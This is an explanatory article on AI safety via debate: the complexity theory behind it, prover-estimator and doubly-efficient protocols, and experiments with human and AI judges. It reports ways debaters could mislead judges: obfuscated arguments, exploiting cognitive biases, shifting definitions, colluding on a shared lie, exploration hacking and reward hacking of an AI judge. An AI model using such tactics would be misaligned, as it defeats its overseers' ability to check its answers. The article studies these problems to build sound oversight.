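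They also prove that coin tosses can lower the limit by at most three bits if the judge may be wrong a third of the time. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Condon and colleagues let the judge read the whole question and count only the bits read from the debate.

The problems for which order log n bits are enough are those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomially long hint that may depend on the question's length but not its content. So in theory, if debate can decide a problem at all, it can do so with very little reading. Showing that an easy problem needs even slightly more than the minimum would be a breakthrough. If some problem in P required log₂ n + 6 bits, every circuit for it would need at least 8n gates, and the best proven lower bound for such a problem is about 5n.

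Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced a different form of cross-examination in 2020, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later part of the debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXPTIME, the class for which dependency formulas are complete.

### One prover and random questions

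A judge can also replace the second debater with random questions. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of exactly the statements that PSPACE covers, with a small chance of error. The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* explains that the randomness is essential because, if the prover could predict every question, the transcript would be a certificate that anyone could check, and the method would work only for problems in NP. The verifier turns the formula into a polynomial by writing true as 1 and false as 0, replacing x ∧ y with x·y and ¬x with 1 − x. It then asks the prover for the polynomial's values at random numbers, most of them neither 0 nor 1. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover who lies about one almost always has to lie again at the next step, until the verifier can check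 the last claim directly. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, Shamir found the proof on 26 December 1989, thirteen days after four other researchers had used a single prover for a class of counting problems.

Shamir's method needs an explicit formula, and nobody can write a person's judgement as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out that IP = PSPACE does not hold in general if the computation may consult a black box, which returns answers without showing how they were produced. Debate still works in that case because it needs only the judge's verdict on a transcript, not a description of how the judge reached it. If a long calculation consults human judgement at thousands of steps, Alice can write out all the steps, Bob can dispute one, and a person then has to consider only that step.

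## Checking whether the players can find the winning moves

The theorem that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE assumes that both debaters play perfectly. If both players instead choose at random in the games for formulas A and B, all eight endings are equally likely, so the exists-player wins three games in eight on average for either formula, even though A is true and B is false.

| Exists-player | Forall-player | Exists-player's wins on A (true) | Exists-player's wins on B (false) |
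|---|---|---|---|
| random | random | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| random | perfect | 1/4 | 0 |
| perfect | random | all | 1/2 |
| perfect | perfect | all | 0 |

Against a perfect opponent, a random exists-player wins formula A one time in four, because it has to set x to true and then match y, and each has an even chance. Against a random opponent, a perfect exists-player wins the false formula twice as often as that. A judge who went by win rates could therefore find the false formula better supported than the true one.

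The players don't have to be perfect for the results to be useful. Suppose each player makes the best move 90% of the time, independently at every turn. The exists-player then wins about 82% of games on formula A and about 10% on formula B. If the players find the best move only 60% of the time, the exists-player wins 46% and 34%, so it takes many games to tell the formulas apart.

This calculation treats mistakes as random, but real players have habits. Suppose the forall-player in formula B always sets y to true. Against a random opponent it wins half its games, which looks like ordinary weak play. But an opponent who has noticed the habit can set x and z to true and win every time. Replaying that game a thousand times would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

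### Tests on games with known answers

The cleanest test is to give the player positions already known to be winning and count how often it makes a move that gives up the win. For formulas, a QBF solver can determine which side wins, and a certificate can supply perfect moves for the other side. Peyrer and Pulina released the new formulas from their 2026 solver comparison, so testers have plenty to use.

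Researchers have tested language models this way on very small games. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played tic-tac-toe and Nim against a random player, a search program and a perfect player. Each pairing played 100 games and switched sides halfway. The strongest models played both games almost perfectly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 of its tic-tac-toe games against the search program and all 100 against the perfect player.

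But neither game is a demanding test. In Nim, players remove objects from piles, and a player can find the winning moves by writing the pile sizes in binary and leaving an even number of 1s in every column. The starting piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 satisfy this rule, so the second player can always win. A model that knows the rule needs only arithmetic, whereas no such shortcut is known for PSPACE-complete games.

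*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Merlin-Bench, a test closer to quantified formulas. In each of its 100 tasks, a language-model agent that can write and run code has to convince a verifier program that a claim is true. Forty of the tasks take several rounds, and these include proofs of true quantified formulas in the style of Shamir's method. Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 21 of the 40, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra passed about 9. Many failures had little to do with mathematics, since mistakes in following the protocol or using the tools occurred in 44% of Sol's failed runs and 58% of Terra's.

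Every claim in Merlin-Bench is true, so the agents only play Alice's role. The benchmark doesn't measure whether they could find the flaw in a false claim, as Bob must in a debate. The tasks also have hidden structure that makes them solvable within ten minutes, so passing them gives no evidence about whether the agents could solve the hardest formulas of the same size.

In larger games, no one can label every position, but a stronger opponent can still expose mistakes. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to design game-playing programs and matched them against specialist ones. On a 13×13 Hex board, the best of these programs won none of its games against KataHex when it simulated 100 continuations per move, and 1.1% when it simulated 1,600. The first player can always win Hex from an empty board, so a program that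 moves first and loses has made at least one mistake. On 13×13 Go, programs that combined search with a trained network won between 0.9% and 1.9% of their games against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program.

What counts as the player also matters. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), agents play Go, Hex and chess with access to a programming environment and may reuse tools they built in earlier games. They can consult the language model at most 32 times per game of Go or Hex. Such an agent may win because it wrote a good search program, which is acceptable as long as a debater would have the same tools.

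### How superhuman Go programs lose

Supporters of debate should worry that some Go programs beat every human professional and still lose to opponents who play badly.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Their best-known attack gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then let the opponent capture it. The attack also worked against other strong programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

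KataGo can search ahead before each move, and this search is measured in visits, the number of times it examines a position. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo without search is about as strong as a top-100 European player, yet the attacker beat it in all 1,000 games. More search helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already tried the first, adding hand-made examples of the ring attack to the program's training from December 2022. The second alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo to beat it. The third was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that all the vulnerable programs used.

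| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on hand-made examples | 512 | "gift" | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on hand-made examples | 4,096 | new ring attack | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on hand-made examples | 65,536 | new ring attack | 27% |
| After repeated retraining against attackers | 65,536 | new ring attack | 42% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo lets the opponent capture two stones for no good reason. The repeatedly retrained version learned to beat every attacker it had faced, including the original one. But *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' own account, reports that it still lost 42% of its games to the next attacker. The vision transformer, which was just short of superhuman strength, remained vulnerable to the original ring attack.

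This appears to be the latest published test of such defences. Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of the three withstands an attacker trained against it.

Go suits this kind of test because the rules settle who won, so the losses are entirely due to the players' mistakes. These losses matter for debate because a winning strategy has to beat every opponent, while a program's rating measures how it does against typical ones. KataGo's rating did not reveal the problem. Debaters would also learn by playing against each other, much as KataGo did.

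Researchers could run the same test on debaters. They would freeze a trained debater, have it defend correct answers to questions with known solutions, and train an opponent solely to beat it. The share of debates the frozen debater loses would measure how far it is from a winning strategy, at least against the best attacker found so far.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Better training might correct a debater's bad habits, but some winning moves are too hard for any debater with limited time to find. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

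Their recipe rests the false conclusion on claims that are about 50% likely to be true. In a purely logical version, Alice defends a false statement F. She picks some statement A that nobody can easily check and claims both A and "if A then F". If A is true, "if A then F" is false, and if A is false, "if A then F" is true by definition. So exactly one of her two claims is false, and neither debater knows which.

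She can split each of these claims in the same way, using new statements that are just as uncertain. A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

Bob's winning strategy is to choose the false half ten times in a row. If he has to guess, he succeeds in one of every 1,024 debates on average. Even if he could spot the false half 90% of the time, he would reach the flaw in only 35% of debates.

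By contrast, an honest argument might have 1,024 steps, all of them true. A dishonest opponent can still say that there must be a mistake somewhere but that he can't say where, which is what honest Bob says about Alice's argument. A judge who starts out undecided between the two cases might check ten steps at random and find nothing wrong. The honest argument always passes this check, and the dishonest one passes it 99% of the time, so the judge's confidence that the argument is sound should rise from 50% to 50.2%.

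RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit number, and a fast test shows that it has smaller factors without revealing them. Alice claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that this is wrong, but he has to choose which part of the range to dispute. If he could reliably choose the correct part each time, about a thousand choices would lead him to a factor. Perfect play would therefore amount to factoring the number, and nobody has published an efficient way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

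Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that testing for factors is easy and finding them is hard, so his failure to find the flaw proves little. They worry more about the physics problems, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied and saw no general way to tell them from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long. In two examples, they had 20 to 30 steps even when only partly expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

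An expert's knowledge may not help them find the flaw in an argument. A physicist can be sure of an answer because of long experience with similar problems, but that experience may not help them find which of a thousand unfamiliar steps is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, the version of NP in which the verifier may toss coins. MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE. In practice, the judge can rely on an argument if it is short enough to check completely, or if it is so robust that its conclusion can be false only when many of its steps are false.

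### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. It applies to arguments short enough for the debaters to write out, and it limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. The honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited time.

The simplest version works like cross-examination. Alice writes out a computation of T steps, some of which require a human judgement, and the judge examines only the step that Bob disputes. Each debater does on the order of T·log T work, and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. With the 1,024 claims above, Bob would read the whole list and find the false one, if each claim is simple enough to check by itself.

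Human judgements vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the case where each answer is random. Small errors could then add up over a long computation. To prevent this, they assume that the computation is K-Lipschitz: if every human answer's probability changes by at most δ, the probability that the computation says "yes" changes by at most K·δ. The debate then works as follows:

1. For each step, Alice states the probability that the result is 1.
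2. Each debater contributes a random number, and the two numbers together determine the result, so neither side can fix it alone.
3. Bob may stop the debate at any step and say that Alice's probability is wrong.
4. The judge estimates the disputed probability by sampling human answers, and Alice loses if hers is too far off.

One example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves one study out of the review, saying there is a 75% chance that a person would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them find the flaw.

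The honest side wins at least 60% of these debates, and repeating them makes the verdict more reliable. The number of human answers is of order K² and does not grow with the length of the computation, but the constants are very large. With the published constants, settling a single dispute takes about 20 million samples even when K is 1. Those constants come from a proof, and a version of the theorem that the same team checked by computer has different ones.

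The more serious restriction is that Alice has to write out every step in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may be able to produce a short argument that only another AI system can follow, when the version for humans would be far too long to write. If Alice split her claim 40 times instead of ten, there would be about 1.1 trillion steps. The debaters could then explore only a few branches, and the obfuscation problem would return.

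The debaters must also predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list relaxing this assumption as an open problem.

### Betting on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each step is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is "yes".
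2. Alice splits the claim into q smaller claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to them.
4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that claim. Bob's next set of probabilities settles the bet, and a human judgement settles the last one.

If Alice bets that a claim's probability p is too low, she gains 1 − p if the claim is true and loses p if it is false. Suppose she uses the obfuscated argument with 1,024 final claims, one of which is false. Bob doesn't know which one, so by the last round he gives the remaining claim a 1,023/1,024 chance of being true. If Alice bets that this is too low, she nearly always gains 1/1,024 but loses 1,023/1,024 once in 1,024 times, so on average she gains nothing. To profit, she would have to know more than Bob about where the flaw is.

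An honest Alice also needs protection, because Bob can be dishonest. Suppose her argument has 100 steps, all true and necessary. Bob can claim that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives the whole argument no chance of being right, but his probability for each step is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing by betting on any one step.

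The protocol therefore requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each step has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ·ε of changing. In the example with 100 necessary steps, ε is 1% and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 100. The claim that most studies support a drug, when 60 out of 90 do, is more stable. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so someone trying to overturn the claim would have to assign each of the 60 about a 25% chance of being wrong. Here ρ is 4, and Alice can win a sizeable bet.

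The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so that a truthful Alice eventually wins back what she lost earlier to Bob's false estimates. After d rounds of splitting, her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, this bound is 1/256, which is small but enough to learn from.

If Alice lies, the theorem guarantees that some Bob can keep her average reward low using only moderately more computation than she does, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol's mistakes are therefore mostly rejections of true claims. This can happen when Alice knows no stable argument for the claim, because the protocol cannot distinguish a correct but unstable argument from an obfuscated one.

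"Moderately more" is accurate only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts. Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. Bob could not feasibly handle a claim about 90 studies if Alice listed them all at once, even though the claim is stable.

The proof also doesn't give a practical way to train this Bob. It shows that he exists by constructing his strategy with a procedure that repeatedly consults the correct answers, which would take exponential time. His strategy depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. Their guarantee covers average performance over many questions, so the result on any single one could still be wrong.

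A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The error was in the definition of stability, which used the probability of each step given the others. The revision uses the probability of each step on its own.

### Sampling the steps

In October 2026 Li and colleagues simplified the procedure. Alice again splits her claim into parts, but now states an answer to each. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. The measure he uses, fractional block sensitivity, equals the ρ of the earlier protocol. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues with that part until a person can judge it.

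If Alice's original answer is wrong, each random choice has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another wrong answer, so after d rounds Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose she splits each claim into 99 parts, ρ is at most 4, and there are three rounds. A full check would take 970,299 human judgements. One debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64, so 191 debates catch it with probability at least about 95%.

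Honesty is each debater's best strategy here on every question, whatever the other does. Bob also needs no insight into the subject. This is a strength, but it makes his contribution unclear, since a computer program given a description of how the parts fit together could make the same random choices. A real Bob would be useful mainly when he had some idea where the flaw was, and the theorem doesn't rely on that.

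For an obfuscated argument, the new protocol is no more efficient than checking every final claim. When both halves of a claim have to be true, ρ is 2, so after ten rounds of halving ρᵈ is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which equals the number of final claims. Li and colleagues proved that any protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking questions needs on the order of ρᵈ of them, even when an honest Bob helps the judge.

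Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They show how a single AI system can prove its answer to a judge when the computation is robust, meaning that the answer stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. The number of spot checks the judge needs is roughly proportional to 1/ε. They cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation, because if the result depends on every human judgement, the judge might have to check them all.

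So debate and its single-system alternative both need little computation under much the same condition. How many arguments this condition excludes depends on the subject. A long mathematical proof can fail because of one bad step, while a conclusion drawn from many independent studies usually holds even if a few of them are flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

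### What training has produced so far

These theorems show that winning strategies exist, but training still has to find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticises early work on debate for assuming that an AI system could solve PSPACE-complete problems, and argues that research should start from what the system can learn.

The experimental evidence is mixed. A Google DeepMind post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compares training language models with and without debate on mathematics problems with known answers. When a single model was trained directly on the approval of an AI judge, the judge's scores kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and fell. With debate, both the scores and the accuracy rose. This is evidence that an opponent can make training more reliable, but it doesn't show that the honest side can answer every attack,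 because accuracy can improve a good deal before that happens.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models, using questions about long texts where they could check the answers. They designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions but still found that the incentives were misaligned.

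## Checking whether the judge and the subject fit the model

Debaters who always find the best move can still lead a judge to the wrong verdict if their dispute doesn't work like the formula game. In that game, a computer evaluates the matrix without error, and every variable keeps its value once a player has set it. Both players know all the relevant facts, and one wins exactly when the other loses. Real arguments often lack some of these features.

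### A judge who makes mistakes

Suppose a judge names the wrong winner for 1% of all possible transcripts, and the debater who should lose can steer the debate to any of 200 endings. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of those endings is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. This figure rests on several assumptions:

- Errors on different endings are independent. If the judge misunderstands a whole topic, the 200 endings may be right or wrong together, and the chance could be as low as 1%.
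- The judge makes the same error whenever the same transcript comes up. A passing lapse of attention gives the debater nothing to aim for.
- The debater knows where the errors are, and the opponent can't block the way to them.

A debater who knows the judge's weaknesses can often keep the other side from exploiting them. Suppose two statements remain, first Alice's and then Bob's, with 20 options each, and Alice deserves to win whatever they say. After any given statement by Alice, there is an 18% chance that Bob has a reply that the judge gets wrong. If Alice also knows the judge's weaknesses, she can almost always find a statement that leaves him no such reply. But if only one of her 20 statements is sound, she has to make that one, and she may lose up to 18% of the debates she should win.

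Errors can also build up as a debate gets longer. Computer scientists found this problem around 1980 in game-playing programs, which look a few moves ahead, estimate the value of each position they reach, and work backward from the estimates. Dana Nau, Judea Pearl and others studied artificial games in which looking further ahead makes a program play worse. In Nau's games, the program's choice becomes almost random as the search gets deeper, because it becomes more common for all its options to receive the same value.

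Pearl's random game trees can serve as a simple model of a debate. Alice and Bob have two options at every turn, Bob speaks last, and each ending independently has a 65% chance of being one that Alice deserves to win. If she wins a position with probability p, then one round earlier she can force a win with probability 1 − (1 − p²)², because she needs an option that wins against both of Bob's replies. A judge who has a 15% chance of getting each ending wrong, whichever side deserves to win, lowers the chance that an ending is judged a win for Alice from 65% to 60.5%.

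| Rounds | Alice can win before a perfect judge | Alice can win before a judge with 15% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 60.5% |
| 2 | 69% | 59% |
| 5 | 84% | 51% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 24% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 3% |

Longer debates favour Alice if the judge awards her more than about 61.8% of the endings, and Bob if the judge awards her less. After ten rounds, a judge who judges 85% of transcripts correctly gives nearly every debate to the wrong side. If 90% of the endings were rightly Alice's, the same judge would still award her 78% of them, and she would still win.

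Real game programs usually play better when they search deeper. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* shows that the paradox disappears when the model treats the errors in the estimates more realistically. Debates may avoid the paradox too if the judge's task gets easier as the dispute narrows. A judge who can't tell whether a bridge is safe may have no trouble reading the expiry date on an engineer's licence. Irving and colleagues suggest checking this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If every new statement still changes the judge's opinion near the end, the debate isn't settling the dispute.

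Debate rules can also forbid arguments that depend on the judge getting everything right, as Li and colleagues do with their limit on sensitivity. Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that exactly 50 do. Wrongly rejecting one of those 50 papers would overturn her conclusion, and a judge who wrongly rejects 1% of sound papers would reject at least one of them about 40% of the time.

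Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority errs 2.8% of the time. But *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, reports that the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single model 89.55%. The top models made most of their mistakes on the same questions.

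### Persuasion as a separate force

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect a judge's random errors to average out during training. They worry about systematic errors, such as those from bias or emotion, because a debater can learn to exploit them.

Experimenters can look for such errors by keeping the evidence fixed and changing only how one side presents it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did this with four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, using early framing, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length (which also added one more supporting reason). Each of 369 people read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty.

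The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). It was applied equally to right and wrong answers, so correctness doesn't explain the gain. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect alone. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect. But training selects debaters' techniques in much the same way, by rewarding whatever sways the judge.

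AI systems changed people's minds more reliably than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (Hackenburg et al., *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). This held even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. Much of the advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system that had to write at human speed and keep its messages to human length.

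Limits on length may therefore help in debates too. In the training experiments described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic at first wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the AI judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle flaw.

A persuasive opponent can offset a persuasive liar if the techniques work equally well for both. Liu and colleagues gave the techniques to only one side, so their experiment doesn't measure what happens when both use them. Without an opponent, nothing offsets the liar's persuasiveness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that language models trained on their own verdicts, without reference answers, learn to produce answers that convince the judge without being more accurate.

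### Words that change their meaning

Once a player sets x to true, x stays true in every clause, but a word in an argument can change meaning from one statement to the next.

Suppose a company has 50 employees. Twenty-five work only at its north office, 15 work only at its south office, and ten divide their time between the two. The company counts each employee once, at their main office. Alice claims there are 60 employees, 35 in the north and 25 in the south. If Bob disputes the first number, she says the ten are mainly based in the north, which makes 35 correct. If he disputes the second, she says they are mainly based in the south, which makes 25 correct. She can defend each number separately, but no single meaning of "main office" makes both correct.

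Alice gains from a change in the order of the quantifiers. If she had to define the term before Bob chose which number to dispute, she would be like the exists-player in formula B, who sets z before seeing y and loses. Leaving the term vague lets her choose its meaning after his challenge, as the exists-player in formula A chooses z after seeing y.

Cross-examination restores the original order. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe research at OpenAI in 2019 that led to this method. In the example, it works like this:

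1. Alice claims 35 employees in the north and 25 in the south.
2. Bob questions a copy of Alice that has seen the debate only up to this point. He asks where the ten people who divide their time have their main office.
3. The copy has to answer without knowing which number he will dispute.
4. If it says "north", Bob disputes the number for the south and quotes the answer. If it says "south", he disputes the number for the north.

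The method requires debaters that can be copied and returned to an earlier state, which is easy with software but impossible with people. It also directly tests whether meanings have shifted, because a debater can ask copies from different points in the debate the same question and compare their answers.

Prover-estimator debate, the betting protocol designed to cope with obfuscated arguments, doesn't include cross-examination. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater could therefore define a term differently in different branches, and the judge couldn't notice because they see only the last claim in one branch. Buhl and colleagues hope future protocols will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

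In 2018, Irving and colleagues measured how much it helps an honest debater when a lying opponent must commit to one answer. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a third program that saw nothing else. The honest debater argued for the correct digit and the liar for a wrong one, and neither could fake a pixel. With six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit at the start, and 74.4% if the liar could win with any wrong digit without naming one first. With four pixels, dropping the requirement to name a digit lowered the honest debater's win rate from 85.2% to 59.7%.

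### Evidence that no one can show

Irving and colleagues say it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Both answers fit everything the judge knows, so the verdict depends on presentation. One way to spot such questions is to ask each debater what observation would settle the disagreement, then check whether the judge could make that observation.

Sometimes the evidence exists but the rules exclude it. In the digit experiment, debaters could reveal only bright pixels. Most successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, for example a 5 as an 8. An honest debater could have disproved this by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a bright one, if the rules had allowed it.

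A small amount of evidence can be enough if a debater can use it to check any claim. Irving and colleagues also tried a game in which two people, Alice and Bob, argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice says a certain spot is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't reveal a pixel, he is in effect admitting that she is right. In informal games, lying was extremely difficult.

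When the evidence is missing, the right answer may be that nobody can tell. Irving and colleagues would let debaters give this answer but make them defend it. For example, Alice might say that a board game will last too long for the debate to settle who wins. She and Bob then play 100 moves, with Alice trying to delay and Bob trying to finish. If Bob wins in time, the question was answerable. If the judge accepts "nobody can tell" too easily, debaters will say it every time. Researchers would notice that, but they might miss a debater who claims to know something that nobody can know.

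Questions about chance cause another problem. Suppose Alice describes how a chain of 20 events might unfold, and at each step she picks the outcome she prefers from two equally likely ones. No step looks suspicious, but the whole story has a probability of about one in a million. Bob can sometimes point to a total or an average that moves implausibly, although Irving and colleagues doubt that he always can. In doubly-efficient debate, both debaters contribute to each random number, so Alice can't choose the outcomes.

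### Values and questions without a yes or no

The matrix in a debate formula represents the verdicts of a particular judge. Suppose a council is deciding whether to replace a library with housing, and two judges agree on the costs, the number of readers and the number of homes. One cares more about the library and the other about the homes. Alice may have a winning strategy before one judge and Bob before the other, without either judge making a mistake, because the two debates correspond to different formulas.

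A simple check is to ask several judges which factual claims they accept. If they agree on the facts and still choose different winners, they probably disagree about values. A vote would then show which values are more common among the judges, but it wouldn't correct an error. The debaters could instead argue a conditional question, such as whether the housing is the better choice for a council that ranks homes above libraries. Buhl and colleagues' proposal excludes questions that involve value judgements.

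People may also hold moral views that they would give up after hearing good arguments, but a debate may not change their minds. Irving and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing debates of different lengths on topics where people's unaided answers tend to be biased.

Whether a city is "safe" depends on what counts as safe. To partly address this kind of vagueness, Barnes and Christiano had judges in their 2020 experiments decide which of two answers was better instead of whether either was true. This always produces a winner, but the better answer may still be poor. Some options are also too different to rank. If Alice argues that Alaska and Bali are not comparable as holidays, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets.

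Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. Using this measure requires a correct answer for comparison. For the library question, researchers would first have to decide whose priorities count.

### Debaters who concede, collude or learn

In the formula game, helping the opponent is bad play. In an ordinary discussion, people often concede a point because they have learned something, and everyone benefits. A strict contest discourages this, since a debater who abandons an answer loses even if the new answer is better. One fix is to let debaters choose their positions before the debate starts, so that a critic who finds no fault can agree.

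If both sides agree, the judge has to ask whether they had any reason to disagree. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, but rejected the idea because the debaters could then agree on the same lie. When one debater's gain is the other's loss, each benefits from exposing the other's lies.

Opposed rewards don't guarantee that training finds every good attack. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. To test for this, they suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't avoiding better strategies.

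Training can also cycle between honesty and lying. Irving and colleagues describe how both debaters might become honest, forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against saved earlier versions of their opponents sometimes prevents this. They also note that a debater who is behind may risk a misleading argument, because a narrow loss counts the same as a heavy one. A judge who gives scores instead of only naming a winner could discourage this.

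### Experiments with judges

In early experiments with written debates, the debaters could usually read a story that the judge couldn't, and the judge had to answer a question about it from their arguments and quotations. Very short debates didn't help in 2022. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that longer debates between people worked better than consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that debate also helped when the debaters were language models, and that human judges did better than AI judges.

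Some of this benefit came from learning what was in the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges and also tested tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

More recent experiments have looked at judges who start with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o argue both sides of disputed factual claims and found that debate worked better than consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues found a larger improvement among people. About half of their 507 participants held a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.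 Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn.

| Judges and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| Groups of people, debate, votes weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Individual people ended only eight points above the 50% that guessing would give, and their 16-point improvement looks large because they began below that level. Their confidence did help predict whether they were right. Among people who judged alone or before a group discussion, 61% were right after the debate, rising to 75% among those who gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Group discussion added nothing to what people had gained from reading the debate.

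Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 showed a statistically significant improvement, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed a drop that was not significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that these models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from debate.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied programming problems and visual logic puzzles where the judge could see everything. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with consultancy, where the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. Debate added 7 to 16 points to a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers on three of five pairs of models, and made no difference on the other two.

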